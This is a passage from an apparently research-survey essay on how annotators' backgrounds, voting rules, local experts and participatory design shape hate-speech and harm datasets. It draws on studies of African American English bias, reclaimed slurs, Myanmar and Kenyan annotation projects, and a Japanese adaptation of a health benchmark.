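Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Workers given no information about dialect said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white. The drop shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author, but it doesn't show which labels were right. Some workers may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and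 the experiment had no panel of African American English speakers to compare them with.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias against African American English in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Later research suggests that unfamiliarity with the dialect is only part of the cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Explaining the dialect to such annotators might not change their labels. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the bias persists in a widely used toxicity model, which scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

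*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) supplied the in-group labels that the 2019 experiment lacked, though for emotions rather than offence. It used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, and only African American speakers of African American English set the reference labels for tweets that used the variety heavily. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of those tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o mini made fewer such errors overall, but its error rate was 2.8 times as high on the tweets that used African American English heavily as on the others.

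In-group annotators reported more of almost every emotion, including anger, than outsiders did. But the outsiders' labels, like the models' predictions, were more closely associated with profanity. Outsiders seem to have taken swearing as a sign of emotion where speakers of the variety often did not. This evidence is thin, because the in-group consisted of three people and only one or two of them labelled each tweet.

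### Ten annotators and one post

Even if annotators share a country and a language variety, those whom a post attacks may read it differently from the rest. Suppose ten people label a post, seven from the majority population and three from the group that the post targets. All three targeted annotators recognise a coded insult and call the post hateful, as does one of the seven. The other six do not, so a majority vote makes the gold label "not hateful". The table shows which label other rules would produce, and what would happen if one of the three targeted annotators changed their mind.

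| Voting rule | All three targeted annotators say "hateful" | Two of the three say "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten | 4 of 10: not hateful | 3 of 10: not hateful |
| Each group's average counts for half | 57%: hateful | 40%: not hateful |
| Majority of the targeted group decides | 3 of 3: hateful | 2 of 3: hateful |
| Any three votes are enough | 4 votes: hateful | 3 votes: hateful |

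The second rule averages the two groups' percentages, so one vote in seven from the majority annotators (14%) and three in three from the targeted annotators (100%) give 57%. A single targeted annotator can reverse that result by changing their vote, because each of the three has more than twice the weight of a majority annotator.

Few projects pay ten people to label each post. If this one drew three of the ten at random and took a majority vote, the post would have a one-in-three chance of being labeled hateful, even with every annotator's opinion unchanged. It would always get that label if the panel included at least two targeted annotators, and never if it included none. With one targeted annotator, the label would depend on whether the panel also included the majority annotator who saw the insult, which would happen two times in seven.

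Munir and colleagues cite research in which people flagged hate speech more often if it attacked their own race. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, cite earlier evidence that combined labels match the views of white annotators better than those of Black annotators, who are scarce in typical annotator pools. They argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it, because they would bear the harm and are likely to know more about it.

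### What majority voting does to contested posts

When annotators split two to one on a post, a majority vote gives it the same label as a post on which everyone agreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied this effect in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal.

The workers disagreed about 950 of the test posts, or roughly half. In 405 of those (42.6%), all three considered the post harmful but disagreed about whether it was hateful or merely offensive. In the other 545, at least one worker saw nothing wrong with the post.

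HateXplain's workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives a way to check for carelessness. When one worker labeled a post hateful and another labeled it offensive, the average overlap between their highlighted words was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Most of the pairs who disagreed had evidently noticed the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate. Each post had three workers and the dataset has no information about their backgrounds, so nobody can tell whether those thresholds reflect culture or individual temperament.

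Muhumuza and colleagues then tried to correct the problem during training. They trained one classifier on majority labels and another on the share of votes for each label. A third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and they averaged these outputs to get a prediction.

| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on all split posts | Accuracy on hateful/offensive splits | Average confidence when wrong on those splits |
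|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 0.71 |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 0.50 |

Neither alternative restored accuracy on the contested posts. The only improvement was that the per-annotator model had much lower confidence when it was wrong. This is useful because a moderation system can send uncertain cases to a person.

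The accuracy figures are not as bad as they look, because Muhumuza and colleagues scored every model against the majority label, which they themselves consider unreliable. When workers split two to one, a model that agreed with the one in the minority counted as wrong. Scored the same way, the three workers would average only 67% on such a post, even though their own votes helped set the answer. Averaging the 106 outputs discards minority views again at the last step, as the team acknowledges.

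Other projects had more success. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) kept each annotator's labels separate throughout training, and its models matched or beat the standard approach on seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* first grouped annotators who tended to agree with one another, which worked better than a majority vote or a separate model for each person. The HateXplain result covers only one dataset and one older type of model. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that projects should change the annotation itself. They suggest, for example, replacing the line between hateful and offensive with a graded scale of harm and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target, but they tested neither change.

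### How much a group explains

Members of a targeted community don't all share one view, so hiring one representative of each group is not enough. Projects that recruit from these communities can make the mistake of assuming that they do.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well group membership predicts a person's labels in three datasets with many annotators per item. No single characteristic, such as gender or age, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item. Two annotators gave the same label 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

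Group differences are real despite being so small. Wang and colleagues treat each label as a sum of three parts:

label = how people in general see the post + how the annotator's group differs on it + everything particular to that annotator

Averaging the labels of *n* people divides the variance of the individual part by *n* and leaves the other two parts unchanged. Suppose half of a community would call a post offensive. Across random panels of three members, the share who call it offensive has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so one panel may easily vote to remove the post and the next to keep it. With 100 members, the standard deviation is 5 points. Three in-group annotators can catch a coded insult that outsiders miss, but they are too few to show what their community thinks.

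Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough to tell reliably whether a group difference explains a disagreement, but many datasets have three to five. Across four datasets, they found that race and gender consistently explained some of the disagreement between annotators. In the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some of the disagreement did not match any possible grouping of the annotators. They also found that a group can be stricter on one comment and more lenient on the next, so pooling all the comments may hide a real difference.

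Some earlier studies found strong links between annotators' demographic backgrounds and their labels, while others found almost none, especially for gender, according to *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025). Small effects and small panels would produce this mixture. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, found that hate speech judgements among 170 annotators were related to age and personality. Some variation also occurs within individual annotators, who contradict themselves about a quarter of the time, according to research reviewed in *Beyond Consensus* (2026).

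Annotators from the same country can also disagree. For *GENDIS* (2026), Koch, Tonneau and colleagues recruited three annotators each in India, Kenya and Nigeria to label how YouTube comments from their country treated gender. Agreement (alpha) was 0.77 in India and 0.72 in Kenya but only 0.47 in Nigeria. The Nigerian annotators often agreed that a comment such as "man must hustle" was about gender, but not on whether it was a neutral remark, praise or a stereotype. Language may have contributed, since the Nigerian comments mix English, Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, and the three annotators may not know all of these equally well.

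### Reclaimed slurs

Slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed for its own use are a severe test of in-group annotation because outsiders are so likely to misread them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the f-word) and a slur against women (the b-word). They recruited 21 annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three organisations for people in AI research. Each annotator labelled 100 posts containing a slur that one of their communities had reclaimed, and six to nine people worked on each slur.

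They agreed very little. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the main questions.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Should a system report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should a system report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

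The last figure may exaggerate the disagreement. If nearly everyone would report an outsider who used the n-word, alpha could fall below zero even though most answers matched, as kappa does when one label is very common. This would not explain the disagreement about reclaimed use, because all the annotators gave the same answer on only 3% to 7% of posts. In almost all of those cases, they agreed that the slur was not reclaimed.

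Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested some reasons their labels differed. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. Others had grown up outside the United States, in places where the b-word was more plainly an attack on women. One person took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

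The study's annotators were not representative of their communities, some spoke English as a second language, and they received no training, which may have lowered their agreement. The study also had no outsiders for comparison, so it doesn't show whether in-group labels are better than outsiders' labels. In-group annotators can agree well on other questions. In the Los Angeles emotion study, kappa for anger was 0.71 among the three in-group annotators and 0.50 among outsiders.

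Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores how likely a text is to attack someone's identity. They measured the average gap between its score and the share of annotators who would report the post. For the n-word, the gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. In effect, the tool scored every post containing the word as if an outsider had written it, and none of those scores fell below 0.40. For the b-word, the gap was small in both cases, at 0.18 for an author in the group and 0.22 for an outsider. For the f-word, it was about 0.30 in both. The tool also gave a high score to a post about smoking that used the f-word in its British sense of "cigarette".

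Better training could fix the cigarette error but not the difference between the annotators and the tool on the n-word, because the annotators' answer depended on who was speaking and the tool has only the text. Developers could try to infer the author's race or sexuality, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance.

### Keeping, weighting and reporting disagreement

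The simplest response to disagreement is to publish every annotator's label alongside the gold label, as AfriHate and GENDIS did. Later users can then apply a different voting rule without paying for new annotation. They can also check whether a model fails mostly on posts that annotators disagreed about, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

Keeping only one label per group would hide disagreement within the group. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) distinguishes datasets that reduce each group to its average or majority view from those that keep several labels within each group. In the ten-person example, a majority label would record that the targeted group called the post hateful, whether the vote was three to none or two to one.

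Another response is to give targeted groups more weight. Fleisig and colleagues built a system that first predicts which group a post targets and then how annotators from that group would rate it. Adding information about annotators cut the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4. Questions about people's online experiences, such as whether they had ever been a target of abuse, helped as much as demographic details did, which is useful where it would be risky to ask annotators about their sexuality or religion.

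*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user of a classifier decide whose views count. A moderator might specify a jury of six women and six men, divided equally among four racial groups. The software repeatedly fills the twelve seats with people from the training data who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and combines the results. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they included non-white people at 2.9 times the rate in the original dataset, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

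These methods can only predict votes, and they predict those of groups better than those of individuals. Wang and colleagues found that giving a language model information about an annotator's background hardly improved its predictions of that person's labels, though it improved estimates for the whole population. A simulated juror with the right demographic profile is therefore a poor substitute for asking someone from the community about a particular post.

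### Someone still has to choose

All these methods leave open whose view should decide. A dataset can record that four people out of ten called a post hateful, but a platform has to leave the post up or take it down. A graded scale of harm doesn't remove this choice, because someone must still set the score at which posts come down. Fleisig and colleagues' software picks out the targeted group automatically, but its developers had already decided that this group's opinion deserved special attention.

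That decision is well justified when a post threatens people who know the threat better than anyone else. It is harder to apply when a post insults two groups at once, or when members of a group disagree about who belongs to it. One annotator in the reclaimed-slur study declined to label posts that also attacked communities the annotator did not belong to. The effect of weighting also depends on whose labels get more weight. Favoring targeted groups would probably remove more coded insults, while favoring speakers of African American English would leave more of their own posts online.

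Gordon and colleagues argue that choosing jurors explicitly is better than leaving the choice hidden in a majority vote, and they are right that a moderator who has to fill twelve seats can at least see who is missing. But the moderator still chooses the jurors. The people whose predicted votes made up the juries in the study had no say in who sat on them and never saw the new comments on which their votes were predicted.

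## Local experts and what they add to fluency

In December 2021, a Facebook page shared an altered copy of the Disney cartoon *The Pied Piper* and captioned it in Croatian. In this version, the piper comes from the village of Čavoglave and the rats have overrun the city of Knin. He herds them into a tractor, which disappears, and everyone lives happily ever after. Someone who knew Croatian but little about Croatia would see a fairy tale with the place names changed.

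Many local readers would see a threat. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, explained the references in its ruling. In 1995, Croatian forces retook Knin in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the killing, displacement and disappearance of ethnic Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors, so mentioning tractors can humiliate or threaten them, according to the Board's full decision. Čavoglave is the birthplace of a singer whose band recorded an anti-Serb song during the war.

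About 40 Croatian-speaking moderators reviewed the post and found no violation, so fluency wasn't enough. It is less clear whether they lacked local knowledge. According to the Oversight Board, Meta at first blamed the limited context available to its reviewer, but the Board thought the moderators had read the policy as covering only explicit comparisons between Serbs and rats. Local knowledge can improve a label only if the instructions allow annotators to use it, and some of these moderators may have understood the post but concluded that the rules permitted it.

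### What makes someone a local expert

A local expert's knowledge of a place and a subject is easy to confuse with fluency, credentials or lived experience. For the Knin cartoon, the subject is the war and how people still talk about it. A Croatian teacher who grew up in Canada may be fluent without having this knowledge. A lawyer's doctorate in hate speech law certifies knowledge of that law, not of Knin. A Serb who left the city on a tractor has lived experience and would recognise the reference at once, but may not know which coded insults nationalist pages use today. A journalist who covers the region may know both the history and the current insults without having lived through the war.

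Dataset builders often blur these distinctions. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 publications about machine learning systems built with experts' help. They often left "expert" undefined and rarely drew on knowledge gained outside formal education and professional certification. The CULTUREMINE survey by Chakraborty and colleagues puts cultural experts and native speakers in one category, separate from "domain experts" such as lawyers and historians. The first category could include both the journalist and the teacher from Canada, even though only one of them could explain the tractor.

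Experts can also do more than label data. In *Translational NLP*, Newman-Griffis, Lehman and colleagues (2021) point out that subject experts know where to find relevant text, which information matters, and what a system's output means in practice. Díaz and Smith found that projects mostly use experts for textbook knowledge, often through annotation. Expert annotation would not help with the Knin cartoon if nobody had collected it.

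### Eight context experts in Myanmar

The Myanmar study by Nkemelu and colleagues gave local experts a larger role. The team worked remotely in the months before Myanmar's 2020 election, after hate speech on Facebook had contributed to mass violence against the Rohingya minority. It defined "context experts" as people whose knowledge of a place comes from lived experience, and in practice looked for people who were active on Facebook and interested in the country's politics.

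Local partners advertised the jobs on social and political Facebook pages. A project manager interviewed the first 12 people to respond, asking about political issues and computer skills. The team hired eight of them, five women and three men, all native Burmese speakers living in Myanmar. They received pay, written guidelines in Burmese and English, and a 90-minute training session by video call.

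The guidelines combined the United Nations' definition of hate speech with Facebook's list of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity and religion. They covered implicit hate speech, and annotators could open the original post to see its context. Lawyers in Yangon reviewed the draft and asked for three changes. The team supplied a complete list of protected characteristics and clarified that criticism of a politician's decisions was not hate speech. The lawyers also warned that annotators might be uncertain about implicit attacks, and the team relied on the experts' competence to judge these. Identifying a Burmese equivalent of the Knin cartoon as hate speech would depend entirely on that competence.

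Such a post would probably never have reached the experts, though, because the team collected posts by keyword. It started with 128 Burmese terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate terms, and three of the experts removed 56 that depended too much on context. A list from a local technology organisation brought the total to 158. Removing the context-dependent terms made sense because a word like "tractor" would return thousands of posts about farming, but it also meant the search would miss threats made entirely of ordinary words. After the team removed duplicates and very short posts, 5,646 remained.

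The eight experts worked in four pairs. For four days, the members of each pair labelled the same 100 posts separately, then discussed their disagreements on a call with the person who had trained them. This was partly to share knowledge, since sometimes only a few of the experts knew the history behind a post. The table gives the number of posts each partner marked as hateful, and the last row gives the average chance agreement, calculated from these counts.

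| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 60 and 76 | 19 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 12 and 4 |
| Pair 2 | 59 and 13 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 6 |
| Pair 3 | 10 and 17 | 5 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 9 and 6 |
| Pair 4 | 17 and 34 | 0 and 13 | 5 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 59% | 88% | 95% | 90% |

Actual agreement rose from an average of 68.75% on the first day to 93% on the fourth, but the agreement expected by chance rose by even more, because the experts marked 36% of posts as hateful on the first day and only 6% on the second.

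The posts were in random order, so a sixfold drop in hate speech from one day to the next is unlikely. The experts must have changed their standard after the first discussion. One of them marked 76 posts as hateful on the first day and four on the second. That expert may have misunderstood the definition at first, or may have learned to leave real threats unmarked because the definition didn't seem to cover them. The same facilitator led the training and joined the calls, so all four pairs may also have moved towards the facilitator's view.

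After the fourth day, the experts divided the remaining posts and each labelled a share alone. If each pair had received different posts, about 4,000 of the 5,646 posts had only one label. The final dataset contained 225 unique hateful posts.

The team then trained classifiers on the data. The best, FastText, reached an F1 score of 0.69 out of 1. This rose to 0.92 with oversampling (repeating rare examples so that the model trains on them more often). The higher score may be inflated, because oversampling can also raise scores by putting copies of the same post in both the training and test data.

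The most useful result came when the experts labelled new Facebook posts and compared their labels with the model's. The model flagged harmless posts that contained words from the hate lists, and it missed hateful posts that contained none of the usual terms. So it would probably have missed a post like the Knin cartoon, but a local expert could have explained why the post was a threat.

The study shows that a team can recruit local experts quickly, even where crowd platforms have few workers, and that these experts can diagnose a model's mistakes. It doesn't show that the experts label better than other Burmese speakers, because nobody else labelled the same posts.

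### Experts compared with other annotators

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) is an early comparison of expert and crowd annotation. Feminist and anti-racism activists and workers from the platform CrowdFlower labelled the same 6,909 tweets for racism and sexism. The activists were experts in the subject, not in a particular place. They marked about 15% of the tweets as hateful, compared with 26% by the crowd workers' majority vote.

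Agreement between the activists' labels and the majority vote was low (kappa = 0.34), but it rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowd workers were unanimous. Waseem therefore suggested that projects could accept unanimous labels from the crowd and use experts for the rest. The activists had an advantage, because they could skip tweets they weren't sure about, while the crowd workers had to label every tweet they saw.

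Waseem also reported that classifiers trained on the activists' labels scored higher than those trained on the crowd's, with F1 scores of 91 and 84 out of 100 for the best set of features. But each classifier was tested on labels from the same group that had labelled its training data. A simple baseline, which appears to have labelled every tweet harmless, scored 78 on the activists' labels and 71 on the crowd's. Both classifiers therefore beat their baseline by about 13 points, and the activists' apparent advantage arose mostly because they labelled fewer tweets hateful. On an older dataset, Waseem's best system was no better than the previous one at separating hateful tweets from others, and much worse at telling racism from sexism.

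*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of 109 annotators, found that crowd workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes all affected how well they matched expert labels for sexist tweets. This suggests that some workers err for reasons other than ignorance, but the study treated the experts' labels as correct, so it could not test the experts themselves.

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) offers a better test of local knowledge, because everyone in the study could read the language. A violence prevention organisation in Chicago chose two local experts, an outreach worker and a community member, who knew the area's gangs and slang. These two and two social work graduate students labelled 1,851 tweets that contained images, posted by people in the online network of a young gang member who had died. The students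 trained for about two weeks, learning local history and spending a week observing users on Twitter. The team did not teach the local experts how to define the labels, because it wanted to learn the definitions from them.

The local experts and the students largely agreed about which tweets expressed loss or mentioned drugs, but they disagreed about aggression. The experts saw aggression in 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets, compared with 2.9% and 4.8% for the students. In about 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not.

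Interviews and statistics both suggest that local knowledge caused much of this gap. The experts could tell hand signs that showed gang membership from ones that insulted the gang. They recognised a drawing of several faces as local rappers who had been killed, and a handmade card as the kind people send from prison. Hand gestures were strongly associated with disagreement between the experts and the students, but not with disagreement among the students. Hiring more students would therefore probably not have exposed the problem, just as the 40th moderator to review the Knin cartoon added nothing to the judgement of the first 39.

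The experts weren't necessarily right every time. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have flagged more posts because missing a threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, and that the students may have been reluctant to reinforce a stereotype about Black teenagers. The experts also admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident. Each group had only two people, so individual habits could explain part of the difference.

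Experts are not consistently stricter or more lenient than other annotators. The activists labelled fewer tweets as hateful than the crowd did, while the Chicago experts labelled more as aggressive than the students did. Knowing a subject can make someone less likely to mistake rudeness for hate, and local knowledge can reveal a threat that others miss.

### Fact-checkers who collected the posts themselves

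In the Myanmar study, the experts saw only posts found through keyword searches. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) instead recruited 13 independent local fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to collect posts and help design the labels. The fact-checkers entered posts as they came across them and gathered 20,297 passages.

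This method can find threats made of ordinary words. In one Kenyan post, the writer claimed to have learned that "such horrible things" exist only in Luo Nyanza. Nyanza is a region, and the Luo are one of Kenya's ethnic groups. None of the words is a slur, but the post blames the Luo for something terrible and so hints that retaliation would be justified.

The fact-checkers labelled each passage as derogatory, exclusionary (implying that a group should be excluded) or dangerous (likely to trigger harm). A second fact-checker then labelled it without seeing the first label. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.23. The second person agreed with 78% of the derogatory labels but only 19% of the dangerous ones, which matter most. The task was harder than usual because the dataset contained no neutral passages, which left only the difficult distinctions. Agreement was much higher on which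 group a passage attacked, with a kappa of 0.69.

Models trained on one country's data did poorly on another's. One trained on Indian posts scored 81 out of 100 on dangerous posts from India but 6 on those from Kenya. Maronikolakis and colleagues took this to confirm that the task depends on cultural knowledge. That may be so, but the countries also differed in language, targets and politicians' names, and the models relied heavily on those names. Like the Myanmar study, the project had no comparison group. It also had no neutral posts, so it could not measure how often its annotators or models would wrongly flag one.

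The GENDIS dataset of YouTube comments fills part of this gap. Koch and colleagues included 1,500 randomly chosen comments each from India, Kenya and Nigeria, so the test covered neutral and irrelevant comments. Models still transferred poorly between countries. The project also shows the limits of asking local people which words to search for. Three reviewers from each country checked and extended lists that a language model had helped to write, but only 776 of the 1,530 entries appeared in the comments collected.

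### Japanese doctors and an emergency number

Place also matters in medicine, where it is often easier to check who is right. OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well language models answer health questions, using criteria that doctors wrote for each conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) compared a machine translation of 79 of these conversations with a version that Japanese doctors had adapted.

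In one conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a user has chest pain. Under the translated criteria, a model gets credit for giving Brazilian emergency numbers but not for telling someone in Japan to call 119, the correct number there. Eighteen models answered three times each, and none of the 54 answers met the translated criterion, but 48 met the Japanese one. As with the Knin cartoon, the wording was fine, and only someone who knew the place could see the error.

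Hisada and colleagues also graded the same answers under both versions of the criteria in the 44 cases where the conversation had not changed. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria with revised wording and on 25.5% of those adapted specifically to Japan. Grading identical criteria twice changed 7.3% of verdicts, so much of the difference came from the revisions. Yet about nine in ten pairs of models kept the same order in the overall ranking. A developer could therefore use the translation with little harm to choose between models, but not to find out whether a model gives safe advice in Japan.

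These differences are not all due to Japanese expertise. A language model, GPT-5.5, searched Japanese sources and drafted the changes. Specialists accepted its version for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Any adult in Japan could have corrected the emergency number. More than a third of the problems the doctors fixed during quality control were mistakes in the original that a careful doctor in any country might have noticed, such as a criterion that deducted eight points for good first-aid advice.

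The doctors were most useful where the draft seemed adapted to Japan but was wrong. In one case, the model had replaced a foreign institution with a Japanese one that did not offer the service in question. Doctors also removed duplicate criteria, split those that combined several demands and changed how many points some were worth. But when two of them independently judged whether an answer met a criterion, they agreed only 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The study had no group of Japanese patients or non-specialists, so it shows what doctors add to a translation but not what they add beyond general local knowledge.

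### Experts are few and costly

Experts' time is scarce and can be expensive. For *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) gathered medical questions from 621 contributors in 16 countries, mostly African, and paid them $5 to $100 an hour depending on the task and their expertise. When only one post in 25 is hateful, as in Myanmar, an expert labeling posts spends most of their time on plainly harmless ones.

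Waseem's solution is to send experts only the posts that crowd annotators disagree on. This works for much ordinary material but fails on the Knin cartoon, because outsiders who don't recognise a threat will agree that there isn't one, and the post will never reach an expert.

A better method is to have both groups label a small sample and train a model to predict where they will disagree. Patton and colleagues tried this and found that features of the images gave useful predictions after only 50 tweets. The project could then send posts with hand gestures to the local experts and leave most of the others to the students. For Croatian posts, the experts might get anything that mentions both Knin and tractors. But the model can only learn references that someone has already pointed out, so experts would still need to check a random sample of the remaining posts.

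Using a language model to write drafts, as the Japanese project did, reduces the writing more than the reading. The specialists still had to go through every criterion, and two more doctors reviewed each case. Their review also guards against approving a plausible draft too quickly, because these doctors did not know which text came from the model.

Local experts can also take less time and training. The two in Chicago had almost no training and labelled all 1,851 tweets, on average within about 48 hours of receiving them. The students needed two weeks of preparation and still missed the gestures.

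### Experts may take sides

People who know a conflict well often have a stake in it. A Croatian veteran and a Serb who fled Knin would both understand the tractor in the cartoon, but the veteran might call the cartoon a joke about a victory, while the Serb might call it a threat.

Such disputes have affected real labels. Two Kenyan fact-checkers on the extreme speech project disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin were minorities. One said they were because most other ethnic groups were pitted against them, while the other said they were the two largest groups and well represented in power. In Myanmar, the problem may instead have been that the team had few members of the minorities that the posts attacked, since it hired native speakers of Burmese, the language of the Bamar majority.

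Using outsiders doesn't remove bias, as the social work students and the crowd workers with sexist attitudes show. A project can reduce it by asking experts separately what a reference means and whether the post should count as a threat. The meaning is largely a matter of fact, which other people can check. The veteran and the Serb would probably agree that the tractor refers to Operation Storm, and historical records and readers' comments can confirm it. Whether the post should count as a threat is a judgement, so the project needs people from more than one side and a written rule for settling disagreements.

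The fact-checkers settled the Kenyan dispute by agreeing on a new category, "large ethnic group", and relabelling every post that it might affect. With this category, they could record whom the posts attacked without either of them having to concede who was a minority. It eventually covered 45% of the targets recorded in Kenya.

### Experts may not speak for ordinary people

Fact-checkers see far more extreme speech than most people do, and two of them cannot represent Kenya. Doctors and patients also want different things. In AfriMed-QA, people without medical training rated answers to patients' questions without knowing who had written them, and they preferred the language models' answers to clinicians' answers. Olatunji and colleagues asked these raters only whether an answer was relevant, helpful and suited to local conditions, and left judgements of correctness to clinicians, so the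 preference doesn't mean that the models were more accurate.

Expert opinion can also be weak evidence, even in the expert's own field. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a critique by Kenyan authors, who faulted HealthBench for relying on doctors' opinions rather than stronger evidence, neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western practice. They proposed criteria based on clinical guidelines instead, but did not test them.

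AfriMed-QA's division of labour also makes sense for hate speech. An expert can explain what the tractor in the Knin cartoon refers to, but it takes a broader group to show how many people feel threatened by it. Sometimes user reports and comments already provide that evidence. Users reported the cartoon 397 times, and the comments below it showed that viewers had understood the reference, so Meta could have learned a good deal before it consulted any expert.

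## Deciding what to label: participation in design and the anticipation of harm

Annotators rarely get to change the labels, as the two Kenyan fact-checkers did when they added "large ethnic group" to their list of targets. An annotator usually applies someone else's labels to text that someone else has collected. Whoever designed the dataset has already chosen which problem to address, which categories to offer and where to look for text. Careful annotation can't make up for a bad design choice, such as the lack of a category for coded threats in the imagined Hausa filter.

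### Degrees of participation

Affected people can have more or less say in these choices. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) ranks projects by how many stages participants join. Crowdsourcing, in which people only supply data, ranks lowest, and projects in which they also help define the problem and interpret the results rank highest.

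How much power people have over each decision also matters. Suppose a team compiling a list of abusive words has to decide whether to add a label for insults that demean someone's profession.

| Degree of participation | How the team settles whether to add the label |
|---|---|
| Informed | The team decides, then tells contributors what it chose and why. |
| Consulted | The team asks contributors for their views, then decides alone. |
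| Collaborating | The team and the contributors draft the categories together, and both must agree. |
| Deciding | The contributors vote, and the team carries out the result. |

A project can involve people more in some decisions than in others. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) describes StammerTalk, an initiative that collected recordings of stuttered speech. Researchers who stutter started it and invited anyone in the online stuttering community to take part. Community members successfully argued for releasing the recordings publicly, but the core team had designed the project without the other speakers.

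Giving participants more control over the labels doesn't necessarily uncover more harms. Researchers can learn of a missing category from one interview with the right person, and participants who vote on the categories can remove one that matters only to a few people.

### The argument that participation reveals harms

Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020), in *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, propose that language researchers work with five groups: the research team, the people who produced the data, the institutions that provide it, the people it represents and the people who use it. They would start from the perspective of those with the least power. The argument for expecting such work to reveal harms has three premises:

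1. Affected people know of harms that developers do not.
2. Participation brings this knowledge out.
3. The knowledge then changes the dataset.

If all three hold, the dataset will cover harms it would otherwise miss, but it will protect people only if a developer uses it to change a system.

Havens and colleagues acknowledge that affected people may not realise a system is harming them, because they can't see how it works. If a filter hides someone's post, for example, they may think nobody was interested in it.

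Still, ordinary users notice some things that experts miss. *ECHO* (2025) bases its proposed method for anticipating harms on this expectation, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* offers some evidence for it by comparing harms that people described on Reddit with experts' lists. The Reddit posts revealed four kinds of privacy harm where one well-known expert list has a single category. They also described grief after a company discontinued an AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent on any of the expert lists reviewed. But the experts' lists better covered harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage, which few users connected to a particular product.

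Researchers learned about these harms from posts the Reddit users had already written, and those users didn't participate in designing anything. Participation therefore has to reveal more than people already say in public. It is more likely to do so in languages with little online text, or on subjects that people avoid discussing openly.

### Tattle's list of slurs

Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that builds tools against misinformation and online abuse, has made two datasets with people who have experienced such abuse or work against it. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor followed both projects in 2024 for *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026). Chandhiramowuli also helped run the second project, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

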